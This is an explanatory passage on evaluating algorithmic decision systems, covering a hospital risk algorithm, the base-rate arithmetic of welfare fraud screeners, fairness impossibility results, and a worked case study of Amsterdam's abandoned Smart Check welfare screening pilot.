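| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
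| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, although it stayed well below 46.5%. The model trained on total cost was the best at finding expensive patients but the worst at finding ill ones, so choosing the best model requires first deciding what the programme is for. Cost was a defensible target because hospitals run these programmes partly to save money, but a hospital that tells patients the programme is for the sickest should select them by how ill they are.

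The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost. With this target, the software still didn't use race, but the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

An evaluator can check other systems in a similar way. She writes down what the institution says the system is for, finds out what it actually predicts, and then compares people who received the same score from the system, using an independent measure of the stated purpose. For a hiring screener trained on recruiters' past choices, that measure might be job performance, although the employer will have this data only for people it hired.

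A better target also does not change the size of the programme. If 10% of patients need extra help and the hospital has places for 3%, most of those who need it will miss out whichever model the hospital uses.

### Counting the people a screener troubles by mistake

Suppose a welfare office receives 10,000 applications a year, 300 of them from people who aren't entitled to the money. The office buys a screener that flags 80% of those 300 for investigation, along with 5% of the other 9,700. It therefore flags 240 ineligible applicants and 485 eligible ones, so two thirds of the people under investigation have done nothing wrong, even though both percentages sound respectable.

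In general, the share of flagged applications that are wrongful is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of all applications that are wrongful, *s* is the share of those that the screener catches, and *f* is the share of the rest that it flags by mistake. Here the result is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.0485), or 33%. If only 1% of applications were wrongful, the same screener would find 80 of them and flag 495 innocent people, and the share would fall to 14%. A vendor who tested the screener on a dataset with equal numbers of wrongful and proper applications would get 94%.

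The accuracy score hides all this. The screener correctly classifies 240 wrongful applications and 9,215 proper ones, so it is 94.6% accurate. A program that never flagged anyone would be 97% accurate. Most applications are proper and easy to classify, so they dominate the score.

The evaluator should compare the screener with what the office does now and with doing nothing. Suppose caseworkers currently investigate 1,000 applications a year and find 180 wrongful ones. Checking 725 applications at random, the same number the screener flags, would find about 22 wrongful ones.

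| Procedure | Wrongful applications found | Wrongful applications missed | Innocent people investigated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | 240 | 60 | 485 | 94.6% |
| Caseworkers | 180 | 120 | 820 | 90.6% |
| Random checks | 22 | 278 | 703 | 90.2% |
| No screening | 0 | 300 | 0 | 97.0% |

The screener finds 60 more wrongful applications than the caseworkers do and puts 335 fewer innocent people under investigation. Compared with no screening, it puts 485 innocent people under investigation to stop 240 wrongful payments. A vendor will prefer the first comparison, but the office needs both to decide whether to screen applications at all.

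A real office wouldn't know that 300 applications were wrongful. Its files record only the cases that somebody chose to investigate, so a test built from those files reflects which applicants caseworkers suspected. To estimate the true number, the office would have to check a random sample. In a sample of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be wrongful. The other 970 people would also have to go through the check, which is a good reason to keep it brief.

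The office's accounts can make the screener look better than it is. If a wrongful application costs £1,000 and an investigation costs £200, the office spends £145,000 to save £240,000. But if each investigation delays the first payment by four weeks and takes the applicant six hours of paperwork, innocent applicants wait a combined 1,940 weeks and spend 2,910 hours on paperwork. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors should count the burdens a system shifts onto applicants as part of its performance.

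The mistakes may also fall mostly on one group. If 1,700 of the innocent applicants have irregular earnings and the screener flags 15% of them, they account for 255 of the 485 mistakes. The other 230 fall on the remaining 8,000 innocent applicants, a rate of 2.9%. Someone with irregular earnings who applied every year for five years would have a 56% chance of at least one mistaken investigation if the mistakes were independent. The software would more likely keep flagging many of the same people.

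How bad this is depends on what an investigation involves. A short phone call is a nuisance, but a month without money can make someone lose their home. The office could greatly reduce the harm, without changing the screener's accuracy, by paying people while it checks them.

### The power test

The welfare office chose software to look for people claiming too much, when it could have looked for people claiming less than the law allows. Auditors checking the screener's error rates would probably never mention that choice. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this risk "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and auditors check the system against that target. The audit then makes the choice look authoritative to the public, even if nobody meant to conceal anything.

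Their remedy is a four-question "power test", which they want organisations to add to existing assessments. The table's middle column summarises the evidence they ask for, and the last column gives ways an evaluator might check it at the welfare office.

| Question | Evidence | A check at the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | Who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why the thing predicted represents the real goal | Find out whether anyone proposed looking for underpayments, and why the office decided against it |
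| Who controls the system? | Who owns the data, model and computing equipment, and whether the contract allows independent tests and a change of supplier | Request the latest log of changes to the software, and try to export the office's own records |
| Who benefits, and who bears the errors? | Error rates for each group, the savings, and the delay and paperwork for applicants | Interview people whom the office investigated by mistake |
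| Who can contest the decision? | Whether people can get information, correct their data, reach a responsible official and obtain a timely remedy | Follow several appeals from the first letter to the final decision |

Suppose 40 people appeal in a year and 30 win. Many others may not have known that they could appeal, or may have needed the money too urgently to wait, so the small number of appeals wouldn't be good evidence that applicants are satisfied, even if the office cited it that way. The high success rate suggests that the office made other mistakes that nobody challenged, but it doesn't show that three quarters of all its decisions were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

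Winning an appeal also changes only one decision. An applicant may get her money while the screener keeps flagging people like her. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want affected communities to have a say in a system's objectives before anyone uses it.

The power test helps an evaluator identify who could fix a problem more than it helps establish whether there is one. A city might own all its software and use it to run a cruel policy, while a private supplier might run a harmless one. Ragnedda and Ruiu accept that a vendor's ownership doesn't by itself make a system harmful. The evaluator still needs criteria for which burdens are acceptable.

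### Deciding that a system should not exist

Some AI systems would do more harm if they performed better. Suppose a landlord wants software to predict which prospective tenants will report safety faults to the council, so that he can turn them away. The more accurate the software is, the more dangerous his flats will become. An evaluator should conclude that nobody ought to build it. A benchmark would not lead to that conclusion, because it always ranks some system first, and even if every system falls below a pass mark, the result implies that a better one would pass.

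Amazon's experimental hiring software is a less clear-cut case. According to *Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2021), Amazon began developing it in 2014 and trained it on ten years of its own employment data, which came mostly from men. The software didn't use gender directly, but it lowered the scores of applicants who had attended a women's college or belonged to women's organisations. Engineers tried to correct this, but the software then relied on other signs of gender, and Amazon eventually retired it. Davis and colleagues argue that the software should have deliberately raised the scores of women, trans and nonbinary applicants, and that if this proved untenable, machine learning should have no place in hiring.

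Organisations often drop AI systems for reasons that have little to do with ethics, according to *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026). The paper reviews research, journalism and industry reports, then examines real cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. It sorts the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development problems, organisational dynamics, limited resources and legal concerns.

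An evaluator who thinks a system is unjust may therefore have more success by also pointing out that it is expensive or that staff won't use it. But if the welfare office drops its screener only because of the price, it may buy a cheaper one next year and treat people just as badly. Doing so will be harder to justify if the office has published ethical reasons for dropping the first one. Amsterdam's decision to stop its own welfare screener, which the next section covers, came with a good deal of published evidence.

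### Deciding that past harm needs repair

Dropping or improving a system protects future applicants but does nothing for people it has already harmed. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes remedy, which addresses past harm, from reform, which tries to prevent more of it. The paper draws on three traditions of thought about wrongdoing. Punitive justice imposes proportionate penalties. Restorative justice starts from the needs of those harmed and asks the people responsible to make amends. Transformative justice tries to change the conditions that allowed the harm.

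Xiao and colleagues applied these ideas to 1,060 incidents from a public repository. In 51% of them, those responsible made a public statement, such as an apology or a denial. Only 15% involved any remedy. Compensation appeared in 65 cases (6.1%), and permanent withdrawal of a product, feature or dataset in 47 (4.4%).

These figures are rough. The repository relies mainly on news reports, so it misses private settlements. GPT-4 Turbo did the final classification and got about 87% of actions right when checked against human coders. As with the welfare screener, a small rate of false positives can greatly inflate the count for a category this rare. Still, the errors would have to be very large for compensation to be common.

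The hospital study illustrates the difference between remedy and reform. The researchers and the manufacturer worked on future versions of the software, which is reform. For a remedy, the hospital could re-rank its earlier patients by how ill they were, contact those it should have selected, and offer them places. Some would have died or moved away, and the hospital couldn't restore the care the others had missed.

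Extra appointments might not be enough either. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) takes its account of repair from the philosopher Margaret Walker. Walker holds that those responsible must acknowledge what they did and that it insulted the victims as well as harmed them. They must also accept that they owe the victims repair as a matter of justice. A hospital that offered the appointments as a goodwill gesture, without admitting that it had passed these patients over, would not meet these conditions.

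An evaluation meant to help repair a harm can create new obligations to the people who contribute to it. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues spent eight months studying Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets on online abuse with people who have experienced it or worked against it. For one project, 23 contributors helped write 2,000 Hindi prompts to test the safety of language models. Tattle wanted to treat them as experts, but struggled to decide what fair pay would be beyond a minimum or living wage, and what rights they should have over the finished dataset.

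Practitioners of restorative and transformative justice have also begun writing criteria for AI. For *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine of them in the United States, then held a group session with six. The researchers drew on these conversations to write 12 questions about a language model's answers. The questions include whether the model avoids words such as "punishment" and "shame", and whether it recognises when the criminal legal system or a university office would make a conflict worse.

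The practitioners mostly wanted help with agendas, records and statistics for funders. Wang and colleagues note that none of the chosen tasks would have the model deal directly with participants in a justice process, so the group accepted AI for some work but not for the part that depends on trust. The researchers planned to run each prompt ten times on each of several models and have annotators compare the answers, but had not done so by publication. Their criteria also suit a particular community, and a victim who wants the police involved might rate the same answer quite differently.

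### The argument for algorithmic reparation

Davis and colleagues want algorithms themselves to do some of the repairing. They call this "algorithmic reparation", and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The usual methods for making algorithms fair remove information about race or gender, equalise error rates between groups, or make a given score mean the same thing for everyone.
2. These methods would produce just results only in a society that already gave everyone a fair chance.
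3. No such society exists, and the data record its past injustices.
4. Algorithms should therefore take account of group membership and direct more resources to people whom society has denied them.

For COMPAS, the program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, this could mean requiring a higher score before a court treats a Black defendant as high-risk. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) now argue that reparation should replace fairness as the foundation of algorithmic ethics.

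The hospital software supports the third step well. It ignored race, and a given score corresponded to about the same cost for Black and white patients, yet it still passed over sicker Black patients. But the repair doesn't support the fourth step, because the manufacturer cut the bias by 84% by having the software predict a better target, without giving preference to any group. A reparative algorithm is a distinct proposal only where an accurate measure of need or ability would still leave a disadvantaged group with less.

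In such cases it is hard to say who owes what to whom. If Amazon raised the scores of women applying today, the women it rejected ten years ago would gain nothing, and some men who had never worked there would be put at a disadvantage. Davis and colleagues reply that structural harm rarely has one culprit and one victim, and that old wrongs still limit people's opportunities. That is a reason to help disadvantaged people now, though some would call this redistribution instead of reparation. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, notes that philosophers disagree about what "reparations" means, and compares approaches to reparations in housing.

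The law is another obstacle. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) looks for a legal basis for race-conscious algorithms in US government-contracting cases, which require officials to have a "strong basis in evidence" of discrimination. A documented history of discrimination would help, but responsibility for it is often hard to trace. The paper also warns that courts could turn against all racial classification, which would make such algorithms constitutionally suspect. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions makes that risk look greater.

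An algorithm can use race or another group characteristic without losing accuracy. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) gives the example of software that predicts cancer risk. If doctors have historically missed cancers in a minority group, adjusting for that can make the predictions more accurate and give more people access to screening.

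### Whether refusal and repair are politics

Rejecting an AI system is a normal result of an assessment, although a critic might say that an evaluator who tells the welfare office to abandon its screener, or to compensate people, is campaigning. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that established frameworks already include such questions. Under the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, organisations make a go-or-no-go decision, and UNESCO's impact assessment covers whether adopting AI is justified. However, the frameworks don't give an evaluator the right to impose her own morality.

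A favourable report also rests on moral assumptions. An auditor who approves the screener because its error rates are equal has accepted that the office should look for overpayments, and that 485 mistaken investigations are tolerable if they are spread evenly.

The evaluator can answer much of the criticism by making her verdict conditional. For example, she might report that the office promised no eligible applicant would wait more than two weeks, but that those the screener flags wait four. She would then conclude that the office must change its procedure, drop the screener or withdraw the promise. The office can dispute her facts or her standard, and the decision stays with officials the public can hold to account.

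The critic has a stronger case when a verdict depends almost entirely on a contested political aim. Davis and colleagues want algorithms in criminal justice to help "keep police out of Black communities". Some residents may want that, while others may want fewer wrongful arrests and a faster response to burglaries. An evaluator can report both views but has no special authority to choose between them.

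### What refusal leaves in place

Refusing a system can also leave people with something worse. Amazon retired its software but kept a hiring process that had produced a mostly male workforce. If the welfare office rejects the screener and keeps its caseworkers' current procedure, 335 more innocent people will face investigation each year.

Human judgement didn't correct much in the hospital either. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that the study was not meant to discourage AI in health care, because people alone can't manage millions of variables.

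This is a good objection to refusing a system without examining the alternative, but the old procedure is rarely the only alternative. The welfare office could simplify its form so that fewer people make mistakes, or check only large payments. It could also use the model to study its own decisions without using it to assess applicants. Amazon's recruiting software, for example, was bad at selecting candidates but provided quite good evidence of what the company had favored in past hiring.

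Caseworkers make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one of them wrongly suspects may get a better hearing from another. A single automated screener can make the same mistake about her every time she applies. Average error rates don't reflect this advantage of human procedures. But an evaluator can test a screener on thousands of cases, while a caseworker may not know why she found a file suspicious. An evaluator who recommends refusing the system should therefore judge the human procedure by the same criteria, and propose a replacement if that procedure fails them too.

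## A worked case: Amsterdam's welfare screening algorithm

Between 2019 and 2023, officials in Amsterdam developed software to screen welfare applications, using most of the steps described in earlier sections. They chose a model that people could inspect, consulted benefit recipients, tested for bias, compared the software with their own caseworkers and ran a pilot before committing to it. They abandoned the project after the pilot went badly.

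The software was called Smart Check, or Slimme Check in Dutch. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of the AI systems governments actually use. Most of what outsiders know about Smart Check comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, in which the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports explains how it examined the model. The city released its code and documents as soon as the journalists asked. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran tests designed by the journalists and sent them the totals.

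### What the city wanted

Dutch authorities had already done a lot of harm with similar software. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the worst case. The national government, aided by an algorithm that produced risk profiles, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. Most were migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated an applicant's neighbourhood, education, gender and parenthood as risk factors.

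In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

Smart Check would do the initial review in place of a caseworker. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and show less bias than its caseworkers. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. In one document, the city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year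 and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

### The model and its labels

The city used an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature of an application, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Smart Check had 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid indirect clues to ethnicity, such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

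Applicants may not understand a model even if its developers can explain it. In *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, researcher Tessa Cramwinckel says that "explainable" usually means scientists can explain an algorithm to each other.

The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled as "investigation worthy" or not, and the model learned which features went with that label. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one ethnic group, the model could learn to flag members of that group too often.

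The training cases were also unrepresentative, since more than half were labeled "investigation worthy" while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. The model therefore learned to distinguish suspicious cases from one another, although it would be used to pick them out from thousands of ordinary applications.

### The Participation Council's advice to stop

A Participation Council of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised Amsterdam on work and welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met with its members twice more. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it.

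Lina Goelzer's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account for Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, gives three reasons for this advice. The council thought it discriminatory to treat age and some other characteristics as signs of fraud. It objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

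The developers dropped age and other variables that might discriminate, used fewer variables overall, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. They still planned to score every applicant, and the council took no further part. Openresearch.amsterdam calls the council's participation "crucial", which is fair with respect to the list of variables, but the council's main advice had no effect at the time.

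Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said later that there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to support the project. Fear of another scandal may well have influenced the members, but that wouldn't make their point about proportionality wrong.

### The first test

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. City experts then re-examined the applications the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls this trial the "pre-pilot".

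The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

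### Four measures of fairness

Here, an applicant is "blameless" if their application does not warrant investigation. A false positive is a blameless applicant whom the model flags. Lighthouse Reports uses four measures to compare how the first model treats non-Dutch and Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Group that does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
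| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people as a share of flagged people | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people as a share of blameless people | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

Lighthouse Reports attributes these figures to the city's original model but doesn't name the dataset. It had results for the training and test data, the pre-pilot and the later pilot, and the evidence about which of these the figures come from is conflicting. The non-Dutch false positive share is 1.29 times the Dutch one, which matches the 30% difference in the pre-pilot. But the figures also imply that about half of the applicants deserved investigation, which fits the training data much better. The figures are good enough for learning how the measures work, but not for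 estimating how many people in Amsterdam make mistakes on their forms.

A group's base rate, *p*, is the share of its members whose applications warrant investigation. It can be worked out from two rows of the table, because

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − *p*)

For non-Dutch applicants, 1 − *p* is 17.68/43.88, or 40.3%, so the base rate is 59.7%. For Dutch applicants, 1 − *p* is 13.70/25.86, or 53.0%, so the base rate is 47.0%. The next table applies the percentages to 10,000 people from each group.

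| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| Missed | 2,435 | 2,614 |
| Rightly left alone | 2,261 | 3,928 |
| All who warranted investigation | 5,971 | 4,702 |
| All blameless people | 4,029 | 5,298 |

The measures disagree because they divide the same mistakes by different totals. The model wrongly flagged 1,768 non-Dutch people and 1,370 Dutch people. There were also fewer blameless non-Dutch people, so each one was much more likely to be wrongly flagged. But the model rightly flagged many more non-Dutch people too, so mistakes were a smaller share of the flags in that group. An investigator who looked only at flagged cases would conclude that the model was harder on the Dutch. The dispute over COMPAS, the American program for predicting reoffending, also involved measures that disagreed in this way.

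All four measures depend on the labels. If investigators had mislabelled a tenth of the 3,536 "rightly flagged" non-Dutch people, the actual false positive share for that group would be 21.2% instead of 17.68%. Unequal suspicion could partly explain the difference in base rates, so that difference isn't good evidence that non-Dutch applicants make more errors.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

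If the city made the false positive share 13.70% for both groups, the same number of mistakes would be spread among 4,029 blameless non-Dutch people and 5,298 blameless Dutch people, so the false positive rates would be 34.0% and 25.9%. As long as the base rates differ and the model wrongly flags anyone, the two measures can't both be equal across the groups.

A more famous version of this result concerns risk scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved it in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They start with calibration, which means that if people have a score of 0.6, then 60% of them warrant investigation, whichever group they belong to. A group's average score must then equal its base rate. If *x* is the average score of blameless people and *y* is the average score of everyone else,

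(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

Kleinberg and colleagues also want *x*, the average score of blameless people, and *y*, the average score of everyone else, to be the same for both groups. Rearranging the equation gives *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). With the base rates above, *x* has to be 1.48 times (1 − *y*) for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 times (1 − *y*) for Dutch ones. Both can be true only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the model never makes a mistake. The three conditions are therefore incompatible unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

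Some pairs of measures are easier to satisfy together, and *Fairness Metrics* (2020) works out when this is possible. For example, the city could equalise both the share of people flagged and the false discovery rate if the model caught errors by Dutch applicants 1.27 times as often as errors by non-Dutch applicants (59.7 divided by 47.0). The false positive share would then also be equal, but the false positive rate would not.

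The theorem rules out complete equality on every measure, but a model can still become more equal on several at once. If, for every 10,000 people in each group, a better model found 600 of the Dutch applications that the first one missed and wrongly flagged 200 fewer non-Dutch people, every gap would shrink. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in comparing the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

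| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people | 18.5 | 10.5 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 13.1 |

This improvement is hypothetical, and a real one might need better data than the city had. But *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) adjusted real models' outputs and improved three fairness measures together with little loss of performance. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) showed that many models can satisfy supposedly incompatible measures if small differences between groups are acceptable. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), the more the groups' base rates differ, the more fairness a developer has to give up for the same predictive power.

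### The city's choice and the reweighting

The city decided to equalise the false positive share between groups because an unjustified investigation can be distressing, and officials wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mainly measured the model's efficiency.

This is a reasonable choice for a city worried about what investigations do to whole communities, but it is less useful to a blameless applicant who wants to know her own risk. As the calculation above shows, even if the city met its target exactly, blameless non-Dutch people could still be about a third more likely to be wrongly flagged than blameless Dutch people. The false positive rate would have been a better measure of that risk.

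To reduce the gap, the developers reweighted the training data so that some cases influenced the model more than others. Among cases that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse for cases that had not warranted investigation.

Suppose, for example, that the data contain 100 people from each group, and that 60 of the non-Western cases but 40 of the Western ones warranted investigation. The developers could weight each of the 60 non-Western cases by 0.83 and each of the other 40 by 1.25, which makes both totals about 50. For the Western group, they would weight the 40 cases that warranted investigation by 1.25 and the other 60 by 0.83. The weighted data then show no link between nationality and the label, so a model trained on them is less likely to penalise features that are common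 among migrants. The developers use nationality only to set the weights, not as an input to the model.

On the pre-pilot data, the method nearly equalized the false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. De Koning took these results as permission to continue.

Other gaps remained or grew. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the city did not try to correct this. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, which the city didn't notice because its bias analysis left out parenthood. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially, apparently because non-Dutch applicants already had the lower rate under the first model, and wrongly flagging fewer of them lowered it further.

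Reweighting can also make biased data look fair. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites research by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The data then appeared fair by the usual measures, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they checked against data from an audit study. Amsterdam's developers had no such outside check on their labels.

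### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real, new applications. According to *Researchworthiness*, the software's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee first checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision, so a flag did not lead directly to a refusal.

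The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher, had been advising the city informally for almost two years. Before the pilot, he had warned officials that reweighting by nationality wouldn't guarantee fairness for subgroups such as migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes. In early November 2023 he recommended ending the project. He argued that the software carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown it was necessary or useful enough to justify that risk.

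Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city executive responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The elected city council endorsed the decision the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000 in staff time and other expenses, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Where the accounts differ

The city and the journalists describe the pilot differently, although both rely on the city's data.

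| | The city's accounts | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the pilot | April to July 2023 (Algorithm Register) or April to August 2023 (Openresearch.amsterdam) | June to August 2023 |
| Performance | Appeared better than the old method, with fewer false positives | More investigations, and barely any better at finding cases that deserved one |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Clear differences, mostly in the opposite direction from before |

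The dates matter little unless the two sides analysed different months, which might explain part of their disagreement about performance. The journalists' account of performance is more credible because they published their data and method, while Openresearch.amsterdam gives no figures. The Algorithm Register also says the model is fairer and more accurate than staff, but it describes the pilot as still under way, so the claim seems to rest on the earlier tests.

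The sources also disagree about what caseworkers did during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim about which performed better depends on caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

The disagreement about bias may be partly statistical. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap (women's rate minus men's) would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so chance alone could explain it. If the rates were 25% and 30.5%, the women's rate would still be 22% higher, but chance would be an unlikely explanation. Lighthouse Reports could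 therefore be right that the model treated the groups differently in the pilot, and the city could also be right that it couldn't tell whether the difference would last.

The journalists had to trust the city to run their tests honestly. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the results, but the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective", which fairly summarizes the pilot figures but is a little too strong as a verdict on the model.

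Groot Wassink ended the project because the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty. No sample of 1,600 people could have met that standard, since a small gap could exist even if the sample showed none. The city's audit office had just raised the issue. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to that office dated 10 October, the city executive agreed to discuss with the council how far it could exclude bias. In the letter, which doesn't mention Smart Check, the executive also rejected a ban on algorithms and pointed out that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect.

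### What went wrong

Some of the people involved think the model needed more work. De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing, and Lighthouse Reports agrees that the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. The training data help to explain why, since a threshold that suits one population can be badly wrong for another. Suppose that 700 of every 10,000 applicants deserve investigation, and the model makes errors at the rates the first version did for Dutch applicants. It would catch 311 of the 700 and wrongly flag 2,405 of the other 9,300, so almost nine in ten flags would be mistakes. The real result should be better, because ordinary applications probably look less suspicious than the training cases.

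Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but not necessarily reversed the new bias, which Lighthouse Reports finds harder to explain. The applicants may have changed since the pre-pilot, the reweighting may have overcorrected, or chance may have played a part. More testing could have helped distinguish these explanations, ideally with a random sample of ordinary applications that investigators judged without seeing the score. The city probably learned less from the pilot than it could have, though a longer pilot might still have failed.

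Another explanation is that the city defined fairness too narrowly. It focused on one measure and corrected for nationality, so the effect on parents went unnoticed. A broader analysis would have caught that effect, but it would soon have had too few people in each subgroup. Splitting applicants into two groups on each of age, gender, nationality, ethnic background and parenthood gives 32 combinations, with an average of 50 people each in the pilot. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a system as fair, which supports de Zwart's warning that there would always be another subgroup to check. It also shows that approximate fairness is possible. The city could have decided in advance which groups and measures mattered most and how large a gap it would accept, preferably with the Participation Council's help.

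Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. She learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after the city had worked on it for years.

The Participation Council argues that the purpose was wrong from the start. The pilot confirmed the council's fear of discrimination, but its argument about proportionality would apply even to an unbiased model. If about 97% of applications are honest, the council argued, there is no good reason to score everyone's personal data to find the rest. Better safeguards might not have changed its mind. The Max Planck Society reports that a right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly in the survey experiments described earlier.

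The strongest reply is that caseworkers already screen every application, and they are biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping Smart Check meant going back to a process with many of the same faults. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always thought so. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. A model that led to fewer investigations of blameless people could have improved on that process, so the council's argument doesn't settle the question for every possible model. But the pilot of the model the city built showed no benefit large enough to outweigh the council's objection.

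The council was therefore right to advise against this project, even if a better screener might have deserved a different answer. The city also didn't need a model to answer the council's question about proportionality. In March 2022, before running the first test, it could have debated and decided how large a reduction in mistaken investigations would justify scoring everyone.

Critics also suggested other uses for the money. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent people from committing fraud. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the rule that recipients must document every change in their circumstances. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't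 applied. Such a program could have the same unequal error rates as Smart Check and would still need personal data, but anyone it flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

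## Who can act on the findings

Amsterdam's city executive could stop Smart Check because the city owned the software and employed the people who used it. The Participation Council had called for the same decision 20 months earlier, but it could only give advice. Like the council, most evaluators can show that a system treats people badly, but somebody else has to repair it or turn it off.

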